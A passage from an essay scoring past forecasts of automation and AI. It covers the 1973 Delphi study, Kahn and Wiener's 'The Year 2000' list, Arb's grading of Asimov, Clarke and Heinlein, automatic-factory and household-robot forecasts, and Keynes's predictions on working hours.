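and a forecast of *x*₀ stays correct after publication. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*, the organisers should announce 40%, because the probability will then be 0.6 − 0.2, or 40%. Simon had published a similar argument about election forecasts in 1954. It proves that a consistent forecast exists, but finding it would require knowing how people will react.

### The 1973 study of AI products

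Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, then applied the Delphi method to AI itself. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), they divided the field into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in it. They asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be sold commercially, and whether its applications were possible and desirable.

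Asking for two dates removes an ambiguity that makes the 1964 forecasts hard to score. The two can be far apart, as three items from the earlier list show:

- **Translation:** In 1954 a program by Georgetown University and IBM translated some sixty selected Russian sentences. Grammatical translation of general text came about 62 years later.
- **Diagnosis:** The Leeds program for abdominal pain dates from 1972, about 51 years before chatbots could interpret most complaints.
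- **Self-driving cars:** In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a journey across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. Paying passengers rode without a driver 25 years later.

The 1964 panel's dates for these three were reasonable or even too late if the panel meant prototypes, but mostly decades too early if it meant products that ordinary people could use. Some of the experts may have meant one and some the other.

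Firschein and colleagues began by warning that machines were still far from intelligence as complex as human thought. In 1974 the same four researchers wrote an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum titled "Intelligent machines are on the way". The warning and the title were both reasonable, because a useful product needs much less than human-level intelligence. By the 1980s companies were using programs that gave expert advice on narrow subjects, some forty years before any machine had a good claim to do an ordinary adult's desk work.

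## Forecasts by Kahn and Wiener and by three science fiction writers

The RAND panels had to name a year for each development. Three years later, in *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave a single deadline, the end of 2000, to a hundred technical innovations they called "very likely". Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. He turned from war to forecasting in the mid-1960s, and the book brought together five years of the institute's work. The list is unusually well suited to scoring because Kahn and Wiener drew it up all at once, mixed dull items with exciting ones, and gave a rough idea of how sure they were.

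### How many of the hundred came true

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge every item independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

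Albright averaged the eight marks for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. This is a fairly strict test, since a forecast that six judges marked "Okay" and two marked "Not Yet" would average 2.25 and fail.

The judges ranked business use of computers, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and cheap worldwide communication, for which Kahn and Wiener had suggested satellites, lasers and "light pipes", among the top items. They ranked human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining near the bottom. They agreed most about plainly worded items and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

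Other people have counted the same list differently. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, had estimated his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and wondered why Albright's figure was so much lower. Grading more strictly than usual, he found that 49% of the hundred predictions had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 hits, though he called some of the forecasts incredibly accurate. The hit rate for the list ranges from about 20% to 74%, depending on who is counting and whether near misses count.

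Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other fields. He thought steadily falling costs had made computing easier to predict.

Automation falls partly inside that successful field and partly outside it. Eight of the hundred items deal directly with machines taking over work:

| Innovation "very likely" by 2000 | Fulfilled by then? | What had happened |
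|---|---|---|
| General automation of production and management | Yes, broadly | Computers ran machine tools, stock control and payrolls |
| Extensive use of robots and of machines "slaved" to people | Yes, in factories | About 750,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide |
| Automated "or more mechanized" housekeeping | Yes, on the easier wording | About half of American homes had a dishwasher; robot vacuum cleaners were a year or two away |
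| Universal automatic credit, audit and banking in real time | Partly | Shops could check a card in seconds, but people still did the auditing |
| Computers as assistants in translation, diagnosis, teaching and research | Partly | Computers were good at searching and calculating, and poor at translation and diagnosis |
| Home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world | Partly | About half of American homes had a computer, but it did not run the household |
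| Cheap one-off goods from computerised design and automated production | Partly | Factories could make single parts this way, but most buyers still bought mass-produced goods |
| Automated grocery and department stores | No | Amazon opened its first shop without cashiers to the public in 2018, and most shops still have staff |

The hit rate for these eight forecasts is 38% if partly fulfilled ones count as misses and 88% if they count as hits. Kahn and Wiener did well on information-handling and factory machines but worse on shops and homes. The housekeeping forecast passes only because it includes the words "or more mechanized", a condition that a new dishwasher could meet.

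Some of the forecasts that Albright counted as misses came true late. Kahn and Wiener expected economical space rockets with recoverable boosters within 33 years. SpaceX first reflew a used Falcon 9 booster in 2017, 50 years after the forecast, which gives a lag ratio of 50 ÷ 33, or 1.5.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of these estimates. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) interprets this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If so, they were far too confident, since they were right 45% of the time. By comparison, untrained people in laboratory tests who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question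 are right 70 to 80% of the time.

The Brier score puts a number on this. If they gave every item a 92% chance and 45% came true, the score is

0.45 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.92 − 0)² ≈ 0.47

With Hines's 49%, the score is 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to all hundred. Adding his near misses improves the score only to 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. In computers and communication, where about 80% came true, the score is a respectable 0.17.

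Kahn and Wiener said they agreed that most of the items had "a great likelihood", which could more charitably be read as a probability below 92%. Muehlhauser suggested that it might mean something between 65% and 90%, which would give a Brier score between 0.29 and 0.45. That is still worse than 0.25, the score for giving every item 50%. Because only 45% of the items came true, giving them all the same probability above 50% would always score worse than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener could have done better by giving different items different probabilities, but they published no probabilities.

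Muehlhauser considered this reading but rejected it because Kahn and Wiener followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter one, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%. This probably takes a loose phrase too literally. They may have meant only that the items on the second list were less likely on the whole, which would be true if the first list averaged 75%. At 75% the Brier score is 0.34, so this interpretation makes their forecasts look only a little better.

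"True" artificial intelligence was first on the list of 25. Its odds were between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or 17% to 83%. This was a much more cautious forecast than Simon's twenty years, but the range is wide enough to fit almost any outcome. "True" artificial intelligence had not arrived by 2000. The lag ratio is 1.8 if the models of 2026 count and at least 1.8 if they don't. The Brier score is 0.03 at the low end of the range and 0.69 at the high end.

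Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thought that hundreds of their sentences were most naturally read as predictions. Their list headed "very likely" is also hard to read as anything but predictions.

### Arb's count of three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought people had blamed Kahn and Wiener for inaccuracy when their main fault was overconfidence, which he considered a separate problem. He wanted to examine the track record of people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it, and used the names he found, which were Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Asimov and Clarke had been members of RAND's 1964 panels.

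This guards against selection bias reasonably well, but not completely. A novelist whose imagined futures soon looked silly might not have stayed in the Big Three, and Asimov was already well known for talking about the future.

Karnofsky commissioned the study from Arb Research, a small research group. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) describes the method. Arb collected 475 files of the three men's books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Software searched the text for likely predictions, people checked the results, and contractors helped to mark each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. The work took about eight weeks. Afterwards Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they could show to be wrong.

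Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been when the author made it:

1. People generally knew it already.
2. It was the consensus of experts.
3. It was speculative but followed a trend.
4. It went beyond the trend, or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to follow.

Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right / wrong / ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate with ambiguous cases as misses | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
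|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

"Technology only" means predictions about what machines could do, without claims about the economy or culture. Asimov did better than Clarke on these, but the gap could easily be due to luck, since 11 right out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to above 90%.

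Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on all his predictions together. This result is suspect because the people who rated difficulty in 2022 already knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true in detail looks harder in hindsight than one that failed. Clarke may still have been more accurate when he was bolder.

### Asimov's visit to 2014

Asimov made his best-known predictions in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), a newspaper article about the 1964 New York World's Fair. He guessed what a similar fair would show in 2014.

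Asimov's predictions about robots were very accurate. He wrote that they would "neither be common nor very good in 2014", but that they would exist. He imagined a 2014 World's Fair where IBM might exhibit a large, clumsy, slow robot housemaid that could pick things up and sort them, while General Electric would have only a film of a neat, quick one. There was no such fair, but laboratories in 2014 had robots that could fetch things and, very slowly, fold towels. He also expected robots for gardening, and robot lawnmowers had been on sale since the 1990s. RAND's automation panel, also in 1964, expected household robots to be widespread by about 1988.

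Asimov wrote that engineers would put much effort into vehicles with "robot-brains", which would take people to a chosen destination without a driver, and that visitors to the fair would ride in small ones. In May 2014 Google showed a two-seat car with no steering wheel, but it ran on wheels, while Asimov's cars floated two feet off the ground on jets of air. He also predicted kitchens that would cook a breakfast ordered the night before. By 2014 a coffee machine could make the coffee at a time set the night before, but a person still had to cook the eggs.

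His predictions were better than the reasoning behind them. He was impressed that computers at IBM's exhibit were translating Russian into English, and he asked what such smart machines might do in another 50 years. But the translations were rough, and machine translation stayed rough for decades.

Asimov was much less accurate about how automation would affect people. He predicted that in 2014 there would be "few routine jobs" that some machine could not do better than any person, but hundreds of millions of people still had jobs sewing, cleaning, picking fruit or stocking shelves. This forecast is unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 62 ÷ 50, or 1.24. He also expected mankind to become "largely a race of machine tenders", which is wrong unless everyone who works at a computer counts as tending it. He predicted that all high-school students would learn binary arithmetic and programming,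 but most did not, though England added both to its national curriculum in September 2014.

Asimov's last forecast, which he called his most sombre, was that people would suffer badly from boredom, psychiatry would be by far the most important branch of medicine, and *work* would be the most glorious word in the language in a society of "enforced leisure". None of this had happened by 2014. American unemployment was about 6% that August, compared with 5% when he wrote, and about one American doctor in twenty was a psychiatrist. Like RAND's automation panel, he had assumed that once a machine could do a job, people would have nothing else to do.

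The results depend on the grader here too. In a report card for Scientific American (2014), a columnist credited Asimov with foreseeing self-driving cars, household robots that do a single job, and the widespread use of nuclear power. All three marks are generous. Asimov predicted work on driverless cars, which is easier to get right than predicting the cars themselves. His robot housemaid was a general-purpose machine, nearly the opposite of one that only vacuums. He also predicted that nuclear fission would supply well over half of humanity's power, but in 2014 it supplied about 11% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy.

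### The quarrel over the grades

Karnofsky thinks the three novelists' record is fine, because they were guessing 30 to 50 years ahead with little visible effort to gather evidence, and Asimov and Clarke still got nearly half right. He is impressed by Asimov's correct predictions, such as a telephone screen for reading documents, but rather less by Clarke's, many of which amounted to predicting unexciting progress. He considers Heinlein unserious. Leech (2022), reporting the result for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly concludes that the writers were neither great nor terrible.

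The software engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions of a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The most accurate of those he could score was right 10% of the time. Most had written after 1980, but two of the books fall within the period. In Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969), Luu found no accurate predictions among those that had come due. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was mostly too vague to score. Where Toffler was clear, he tended to pick out trends that were about to end, such as ever faster population growth.

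Luu then turned to Arb's grading and had three complaints:

- **Near misses:** Karnofsky leaves out everything Arb marked as "ambiguous or near miss". Luu thinks a near miss is a miss. Counting the whole category that way lowers the combined hit rate of the three writers from 44% to 37%, and Luu's own rule would give something in between, because he would still leave out the truly ambiguous cases.
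- **Statements that could not fail:** Arb marked as right a claim that computers' power to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu would not have scored it, since "may well" is compatible with any outcome.
- **Unfair comparison:** Karnofsky uses the record to argue that people should take today's forecasts of advanced AI seriously. Luu objects that half marks on vague predictions tell us little about precise ones.

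The mark for one of Heinlein's predictions depends on the meaning of "control". In 1949 he predicted that an electronic "brain" and a continent-wide radar net would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, citing autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant a central computer actively flying the planes, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous. The reader still thought it a plain miss, and Heinlein's own words support the reader. In 1980 he wrote that a totally automated traffic control system "ought to be built", so he didn't think anyone had built it. At that time computers only tracked flights, and human controllers gave the orders.

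Clarke's predictions show that a hit rate also depends on how the grader divides up predictions and what evidence the grader accepts. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, slightly outside the period, he wrote that the descendants of factory robots would increasingly work as undersea explorers, builders, crime fighters, inspectors of nuclear plants and "cybernetic companions". Arb split this sentence into five predictions and marked four of them right. Arb's evidence for "crime fighters" was some police robot dogs and a bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction could have scored it as one hit or one miss.

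The other way is to supply a date. Most of the predictions had none, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away, without saying when. Arb set the year at 1997 and marked him wrong, noting that such surgery was still rare. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke had also predicted that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists in this way, so marking him wrong is defensible, but not for missing a deadline he never set.

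Arb's scoring date also matters. In the same 1986 book, Clarke wrote that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain when these computers came on the market. Arb marked this wrong in 2022, a correct score for 2019. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

A fairer test of Luu's objections uses only predictions that had a definite date, concerned technology alone and were difficult. Karnofsky's tables contain 18 of these with a clear outcome, and 11 (61%) were right. That is better than the overall rate, so vague wording can't fully explain the three men's success. But the sample is small, and Karnofsky thought one of Clarke's correct predictions in it was not very bold.

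Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about the facts than their verdicts suggest. Luu accepts that the three novelists did much better than the futurists he scored, even under stricter scoring. Karnofsky admits that there is no benchmark for judging whether 44% is good. In his 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser takes a position between theirs, because he found most old forecasts too vague to settle the matter.

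### Scoring by machine

If graders disagree this much, a language model might at least apply the same standard to every prediction. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes how Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, tried grading with one in January 2025. He had intended to use Asimov's 1964 article, but OpenAI's content filter kept blocking it, so he used a shorter one about the year 2019 that Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star at the end of 1983.

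The first model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A newer model, o1, was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reported, the model found 15 predictions, while Arb's people had found 14. Ten of Arb's predictions matched ones the model found, and the model gave seven of those the same mark as Arb had. It missed two predictions about birth rates, probably because Spicer had told it to look for technology, and two about space, which it had probably merged with others.

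The model generally marked more harshly than Arb, as Luu would have. A model gave zero to Asimov's 1964 forecast that gadgets would relieve people of tedious jobs, even though its reasoning began with office software that had done that.

Seven matching marks out of ten is weak evidence, because with three possible marks two careless graders would often agree by chance. Spicer also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's, and expected about 90% agreement if he gave it more examples. This would make the model reproduce the judgments of Arb's graders, including any excess generosity, which is the point in dispute. A better test would be to have the model grade the predictions once under Luu's rules and once under Arb's, and compare the hit rates.

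The method would save a lot of labor if it worked. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, asked readers to suggest other forecasters, aiming to score many more records. But the model only extracted and scored predictions, so people still have to find and copy the old books and articles, which took five of the roughly eight person-weeks Arb spent.

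## Forecasts of the automatic factory and the household robot

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about factories were easy to fulfil because they required only wide use of automation and robots. Other forecasters went further and described a factory with nobody on the shop floor. The inventor E. W. Leaver and the physicist J. J. Brown, two Canadians who had done wartime research on radar, published one of the most influential descriptions, "Machines Without Men", in Fortune magazine in November 1946.

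### Leaver and Brown's plan

Leaver and Brown imagined a factory as clean and continuous as a hydroelectric plant, as Noble recounts in *Forces of Production*, a history of automatic machine tools. It would have three groups of equipment:

1. Sensors, punched tape and a computer would gather, store and process information.
2. Control units would turn the computer's output into commands for motors, check each movement against its command and correct the error.
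3. Conveyors, machine tools and "hand-arm machines", or industrial robots, would move and shape the parts.

An engineer would list every operation a part needed, and the computer would then direct the cutting, inspection, assembly and packing. Only managers and a small technical staff would remain.

Automatic machines of the time usually made one product, so a machine that drilled a particular engine block was nearly useless once the engine changed. Leaver and Brown wanted machines that could each perform an operation, such as drilling or gripping, on any part, with new instructions for each job. They were right about this. In 1952 engineers at MIT demonstrated numerical control, in which a machine tool follows coded instructions on punched tape. The first mass-produced industrial robot, Unimate, began work at General Motors in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of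 Computer History*. It followed commands stored on a magnetic drum and stacked hot pieces of die-cast metal.

Leaver and Brown set no date, so their forecast has no lag ratio. They were far too optimistic in writing that the electronic devices were "all now available in reasonably efficient form". The computer they had in mind, ENIAC, filled a room and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, one of which failed every day or two. They also expected factories to need less money for fixed equipment, but programmable machines turned out to cost much more than ordinary ones.

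Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, that the new equipment would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis over jobs would follow in ten to twenty years. In 1969 most metalworking factories still did not have even one numerically controlled machine.

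Meanwhile, the word "automation" was spreading with a more modest meaning. Del Harder, a Ford executive, introduced it in late 1946 according to *Automated manufacturing planning*, or in 1947 according to Noble. He meant more machinery for passing parts from one press or cutting tool to the next. By October 1948 his department had approved about 500 such devices, almost none of which used computers or feedback control. People who read that Ford was automating could easily have thought it was building Leaver and Brown's factory.

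### Diebold's doubts

The management consultant John Diebold titled his 1952 book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory*, but he knew that such a factory was far off. He had led a group of Harvard Business School students who wrote a report on the subject, which *Diebold and the automatic factory* (McCarty, 2022) places just before the book. According to BusinessWeek's *How a Robot Factory Would Work* (1951), the report's main conclusion was that factories making separate objects would struggle to copy the automatic methods of oil refineries, because the factories' machines were inflexible and some product designs were unsuitable.

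A refinery is easier to automate than a factory that makes metal parts because oil flows through pipes. A sensor measures the oil's temperature or pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the desired value and opens or closes a valve. A metal part has to be picked up, turned the right way round, clamped, cut, released and carried to the next machine, and the next part may have a different shape. Diebold's example of perhaps the first automatic factory, a flour mill that Oliver Evans built near Philadelphia in 1784, also handled a material that flows.

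Refineries came close to running without shop-floor workers. When Shell's workers went on strike in August 1962, supervisors kept the company's Houston refinery at nearly full capacity. Leaver and Brown's forecast would have been right within about 16 years if it had covered only such plants.

For other industries, Diebold proposed redesigning the product so that a machine could make it. The British engineer John Sargrove had already tried this with radios, replacing much of the loose wiring with metal that a machine could spray onto plastic panels. Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, a study of automatic control in British industry, reports that the press called both Sargrove's equipment of 1948 and a 1923 machine for Morris car engines "automatic factories". Both ultimately failed because they were too ambitious for their time.

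### The production engineers' dates

The International Institution for Production Engineering Research (CIRP) produced forecasts with precise dates. M. Eugene Merchant, of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, ran a Delphi study for it and summarised the results in a 1975 paper. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reprints the summary. The engineers reached good consensus on 94 events, and Merchant wrote that 24 of these strongly indicated that the automatic factory would be "a full-blown reality" well before 2000.

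Merchant chose three events to sum up the forecast. Lag ratios should start from the date when the engineers answered. They had probably answered by 1971, because *Nel/mtira Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools* (Davies, Bruce and De Barr, 1975) cites a version of the forecast that Merchant published that year.

| Forecast | Median | Outcome by December 2026 | Lag ratio from 1971 |
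|---|---|---|---|
| Software that automates and optimises every step in making a part, in wide use | 1980 | Unresolved: software plans much of the cutting, but people still choose clamps, check plans and set up machines | At least 6.1 |
| Complete plants under the on-line control of a central computer | 1985 | 2001, if a few nearly unattended plants count; otherwise unresolved | 2.1, or at least 3.9 |
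| More than half of new machine tools built into linked systems that move parts automatically | 1990 | Unresolved: most new machine tools still work alone or with a simple loader | At least 2.9 |

These ratios understate how far off the engineers' forecasts were. In 1975 Merchant was still giving 1980 as the date, and counting from then would raise the minimum ratio for the software forecast to 10.2.

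The software forecast had some basis. In 1959 MIT had demonstrated APT, a programming language that let an engineer describe a shape and have a computer work out the path of the cutting tool. But someone must also decide how to hold the metal, in what order to cut it, and what to do when a thin wall bends under the tool.

The best example of a whole automated plant is a Fanuc factory in Japan, where robots have built other robots since 2001. It can run for up to 30 days without supervision. Many other factories run "lights out" at night or between shifts, but few do so all the time, and people usually load the raw parts and remove the finished ones. Baudin objects that Merchant seemed to treat metalworking as the whole of manufacturing. If refineries and chemical plants are included, the forecast looks better, since some were under computer control before the engineers answered.

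The forecast about machine tools was the clearest failure. Only about one in twenty American machine tools was numerically controlled in 1983, more than thirty years after MIT began work on the idea. Flexible manufacturing systems, which link several such tools with automatic carriers to make different parts in any order, remained a small part of the market and were often not very flexible. In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School found that American systems made an average of 10 kinds of part, compared with 93 for Japanese ones.

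### One computer or many

Merchant's engineers expected a central computer to run the factory, and so did many businessmen. Time's 1955 article *The Brain Builders* described a "big robot" that would start and stop production lines, correct faulty work, inspect the product and ship it, but said total automation was "a long step away".

Baudin points out that by 1975 minicomputers and programmable logic controllers (small, rugged computers that switch machinery on and off in response to sensors) were already taking over industrial control from large central computers. Hamilton notes that the minicomputer was originally developed for industrial automation. If a central computer fails, the whole plant stops, whereas a failed controller stops one machine. Microprocessors then became cheap enough for manufacturers to build a computer into each tool instead of sharing one among many.

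Factories do use central computers, but mostly for different work from what the engineers expected. The computers schedule orders, track parts and send programs to the machines, while controllers beside the machines handle the movements. Leaver and Brown came closer to this in 1946 because they gave each machine its own sensors and feedback, although they too put a master control panel in the middle.

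### What held factories back

The variety of parts was the main obstacle to the automatic factory, and it made the problem of cost worse. Noble explains that metalworkers did most of their work in batches on general-purpose machines. If, for example, preparing the program and clamps for a part costs $1,000 and automation then saves $5 on each copy, the factory gains only by making more than 200 copies, and many batches are far smaller.

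Four British companies developed numerical control systems in the mid-1950s, when newspapers were full of stories about automation, but all four abandoned their early projects for lack of buyers. Hamilton mostly blames the conservatism of the traditional machine-tool makers. That may be right, but potential buyers may also have calculated that the systems weren't worth the money, which was often true for small batches.

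Maintenance and integration become harder as more machines depend on one another. Suppose that each machine on a line works 98% of the time, that breakdowns are independent, and that the line stops whenever one machine does. The share of time a line of *n* machines runs is

0.98ⁿ

which is about 82% for ten machines and 36% for fifty. Stores of half-finished parts between the machines help, but they take up space and money. Keeping a few workers who can clear a jam in a minute is often cheaper.

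In the 1980s, General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. Newspapers reported that robots at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, were spraying paint on one another and breaking windows. Only about 15% of the roughly 40,000 programmable devices in the company's factories could exchange data with equipment outside their own group. Its joint venture with Toyota in California was much more productive with modest automation and mostly former General Motors workers, so better organisation did more for productivity than robots.

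Car makers automated body welding and painting, where every car has the same steel shape in the same place. People still do most of the final assembly, which involves fitting floppy wiring, seats and trim. Tesla tried to automate more of it, and in 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the company's excessive automation a mistake.

Robots have nonetheless spread widely. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. But factory workers still outnumber them. The federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives a world average of 132 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for about 76 people, and a figure of 307 for the United States. South Korea has the highest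 density, at 1,220 according to Wiley Industry News (2026), or one robot for about eight people. These ratios depend heavily on how a country counts its workers. The federation had put China at 470 for 2023, but after China's statistics office updated its labour data, the next figure was 166.

### Robots in the home

Forecasts of household robots had earlier deadlines than most factory forecasts and did even worse. In 1964 Meredith Thring, a professor of mechanical engineering in London, expected robots to do most routine housework, including washing up and making beds, by around 1984. The same year, RAND's automation panel gave a date of about 1988. Thring's forecast is unresolved after 62 years, and he expected it to take 20, so its lag ratio is at least 3.1.

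In 1984 shops sold Hero Jr., a robot kit that, according to the Computer History Museum, could find its way along hallways by sonar, play games, sing and act as an alarm clock. The Omnibot 2000, released in 1985, could carry objects and repeat movements that its owner had recorded on a cassette player in its chest, but neither robot could wash dishes.

The first household robot to sell in large numbers was iRobot's Roomba, which went on sale in 2002 and did one job, cleaning floors by itself while avoiding obstacles. Rodney Brooks, one of iRobot's founders, had studied insect-like reflexes at MIT as an alternative to a central "brain", and the early Roombas cleaned without a map of the room. This was possible because a floor is flat and a vacuum cleaner can go around most things without picking them up.

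Single-purpose machines still dominate. Sales of consumer robots rose 37% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Worldwide sales of full-size humanoid robots for commercial and professional work were only about 7,000 that year, and many of these robots needed a person to steer them remotely. Liao (2026), in *China's robot vacuum makers race ahead as innovation cycle outpaces smartphones*, reports that makers of service robots compete fiercely, while manufacturers can't yet produce humanoids at a meaningful scale.

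In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for general housework, at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a person controlling it remotely. Its performance was very close to that of the slow, clumsy housemaid Asimov had imagined for 2014. In September 2026 the federation still listed "robust manipulation", meaning reliable handling of objects, among the things humanoids needed before they could become practical everyday tools.

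### Why handling lagged behind calculation

Forecasters tended to judge how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard people find it. People find chess hard and clearing a table easy, so a machine that could play chess seemed close to being able to do housework. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers more easily than they match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had very little time to evolve.

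A chess program is given the exact position of every piece, and nothing changes until someone moves. A robot at a sink has to find the edge of a wet, shiny mug behind a pan, guess the mug's weight, choose a grip and tighten it if the mug begins to slip. Early robots spent most of their computing time on vision. Shakey moved at about two metres an hour, and in 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, needed about five hours to cross a room with chairs in it.

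Mistakes also matter more in the physical world, because a robot can't undo breaking a glass the way a chess program can take back a bad move it tried in memory. A robot that grasps objects correctly 95% of the time will clear 30 of them without a mistake only about one time in five. Factories avoid this problem by putting each part in exactly the same place, which is why Unimate could work without seeing anything, but families won't arrange their kitchens that way for a robot.

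The dishwasher avoids the problem by Diebold's method. Its designers changed the task so that water jets in a closed box could do it, and left the awkward part, loading and unloading, to people.

Learning from examples has advanced robotic handling more slowly than language processing. Language models could start from an enormous stock of existing text, but nobody had kept a comparable record of the forces and finger movements in everyday work. Robot companies have had to collect that data, often by having people steer the machines. Today's humanoids still depend partly on these operators, but the data collected this way might eventually let the robots work without them.

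## Forecasts of mass unemployment and shorter hours

Most people who wrote about the automatic factory asked when the machines would come, but a smaller group assumed they would come and asked what would happen to the workers. Between 1930 and 1966, this group variously predicted a life of leisure, a slump worse than the Great Depression and the end of the wage system. One of its members, an official American commission, expected the labour market to carry on much as before.

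### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as the Depression was setting in, to persuade readers that it was temporary. He reasoned that capital growing by 2% a year would multiply about seven times in a century, and that technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. He predicted that people in "progressive countries" would live four to eight times as well in 2030. The struggle to make a living might be over by then, he thought, if there were no important wars or increases in population.

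Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week also depended on a claim about what people want. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above our neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy the absolute ones and then prefer to spend their energy on non-economic purposes. Most would still need a little work to be contented, so they would share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

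Keynes's forecast of living standards was very accurate. Output per person is now between seven and eight times its 1930 level in the United States and about five times in Britain. He had assumed no major wars and no large increase in population, but output grew this much despite the Second World War and a quadrupling of the world's population.

Keynes's forecast of working hours was poor. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reported in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that Americans worked an average of 2,440 hours a year in 1930 and 1,999 in 1964. They now work about 1,800, or just under 35 a week. A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. The deadline is 2030, so the forecast is formally unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 0.96, but Americans would have to cut their working hours by more than half in four years to fulfil it.

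Keynes expected working hours to fall faster than they had over the previous century. The American full-time week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and another fall of the same size would have brought it to 25 by 2030, but he predicted 15. Instead, the decline slowed, with annual working hours falling by about 13 a year between 1930 and 1964 and by about three a year since.

People could have had Keynes's fifteen-hour week, which at today's output per hour would give an income per person more than three times that of 1930. They mostly took higher incomes instead. Keynes had already given one reason when he admitted that relative needs may be insatiable. But he seems not to have expected new absolute needs to arise, such as the need for antibiotics, which nobody felt in 1930 because there were none to buy.

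Workers did not choose their hours entirely freely. Few employers offer fifteen-hour-a-week jobs at a proportionate wage, and in the United States health insurance usually comes with full-time work. Germans work about 1,330 hours a year, a quarter less than Americans, partly because more of them have part-time jobs. The two countries have much the same machines, so technology alone can't have determined how many hours people work. People also gained some leisure by spending more years in school and in retirement.

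### Wiener's slave labour

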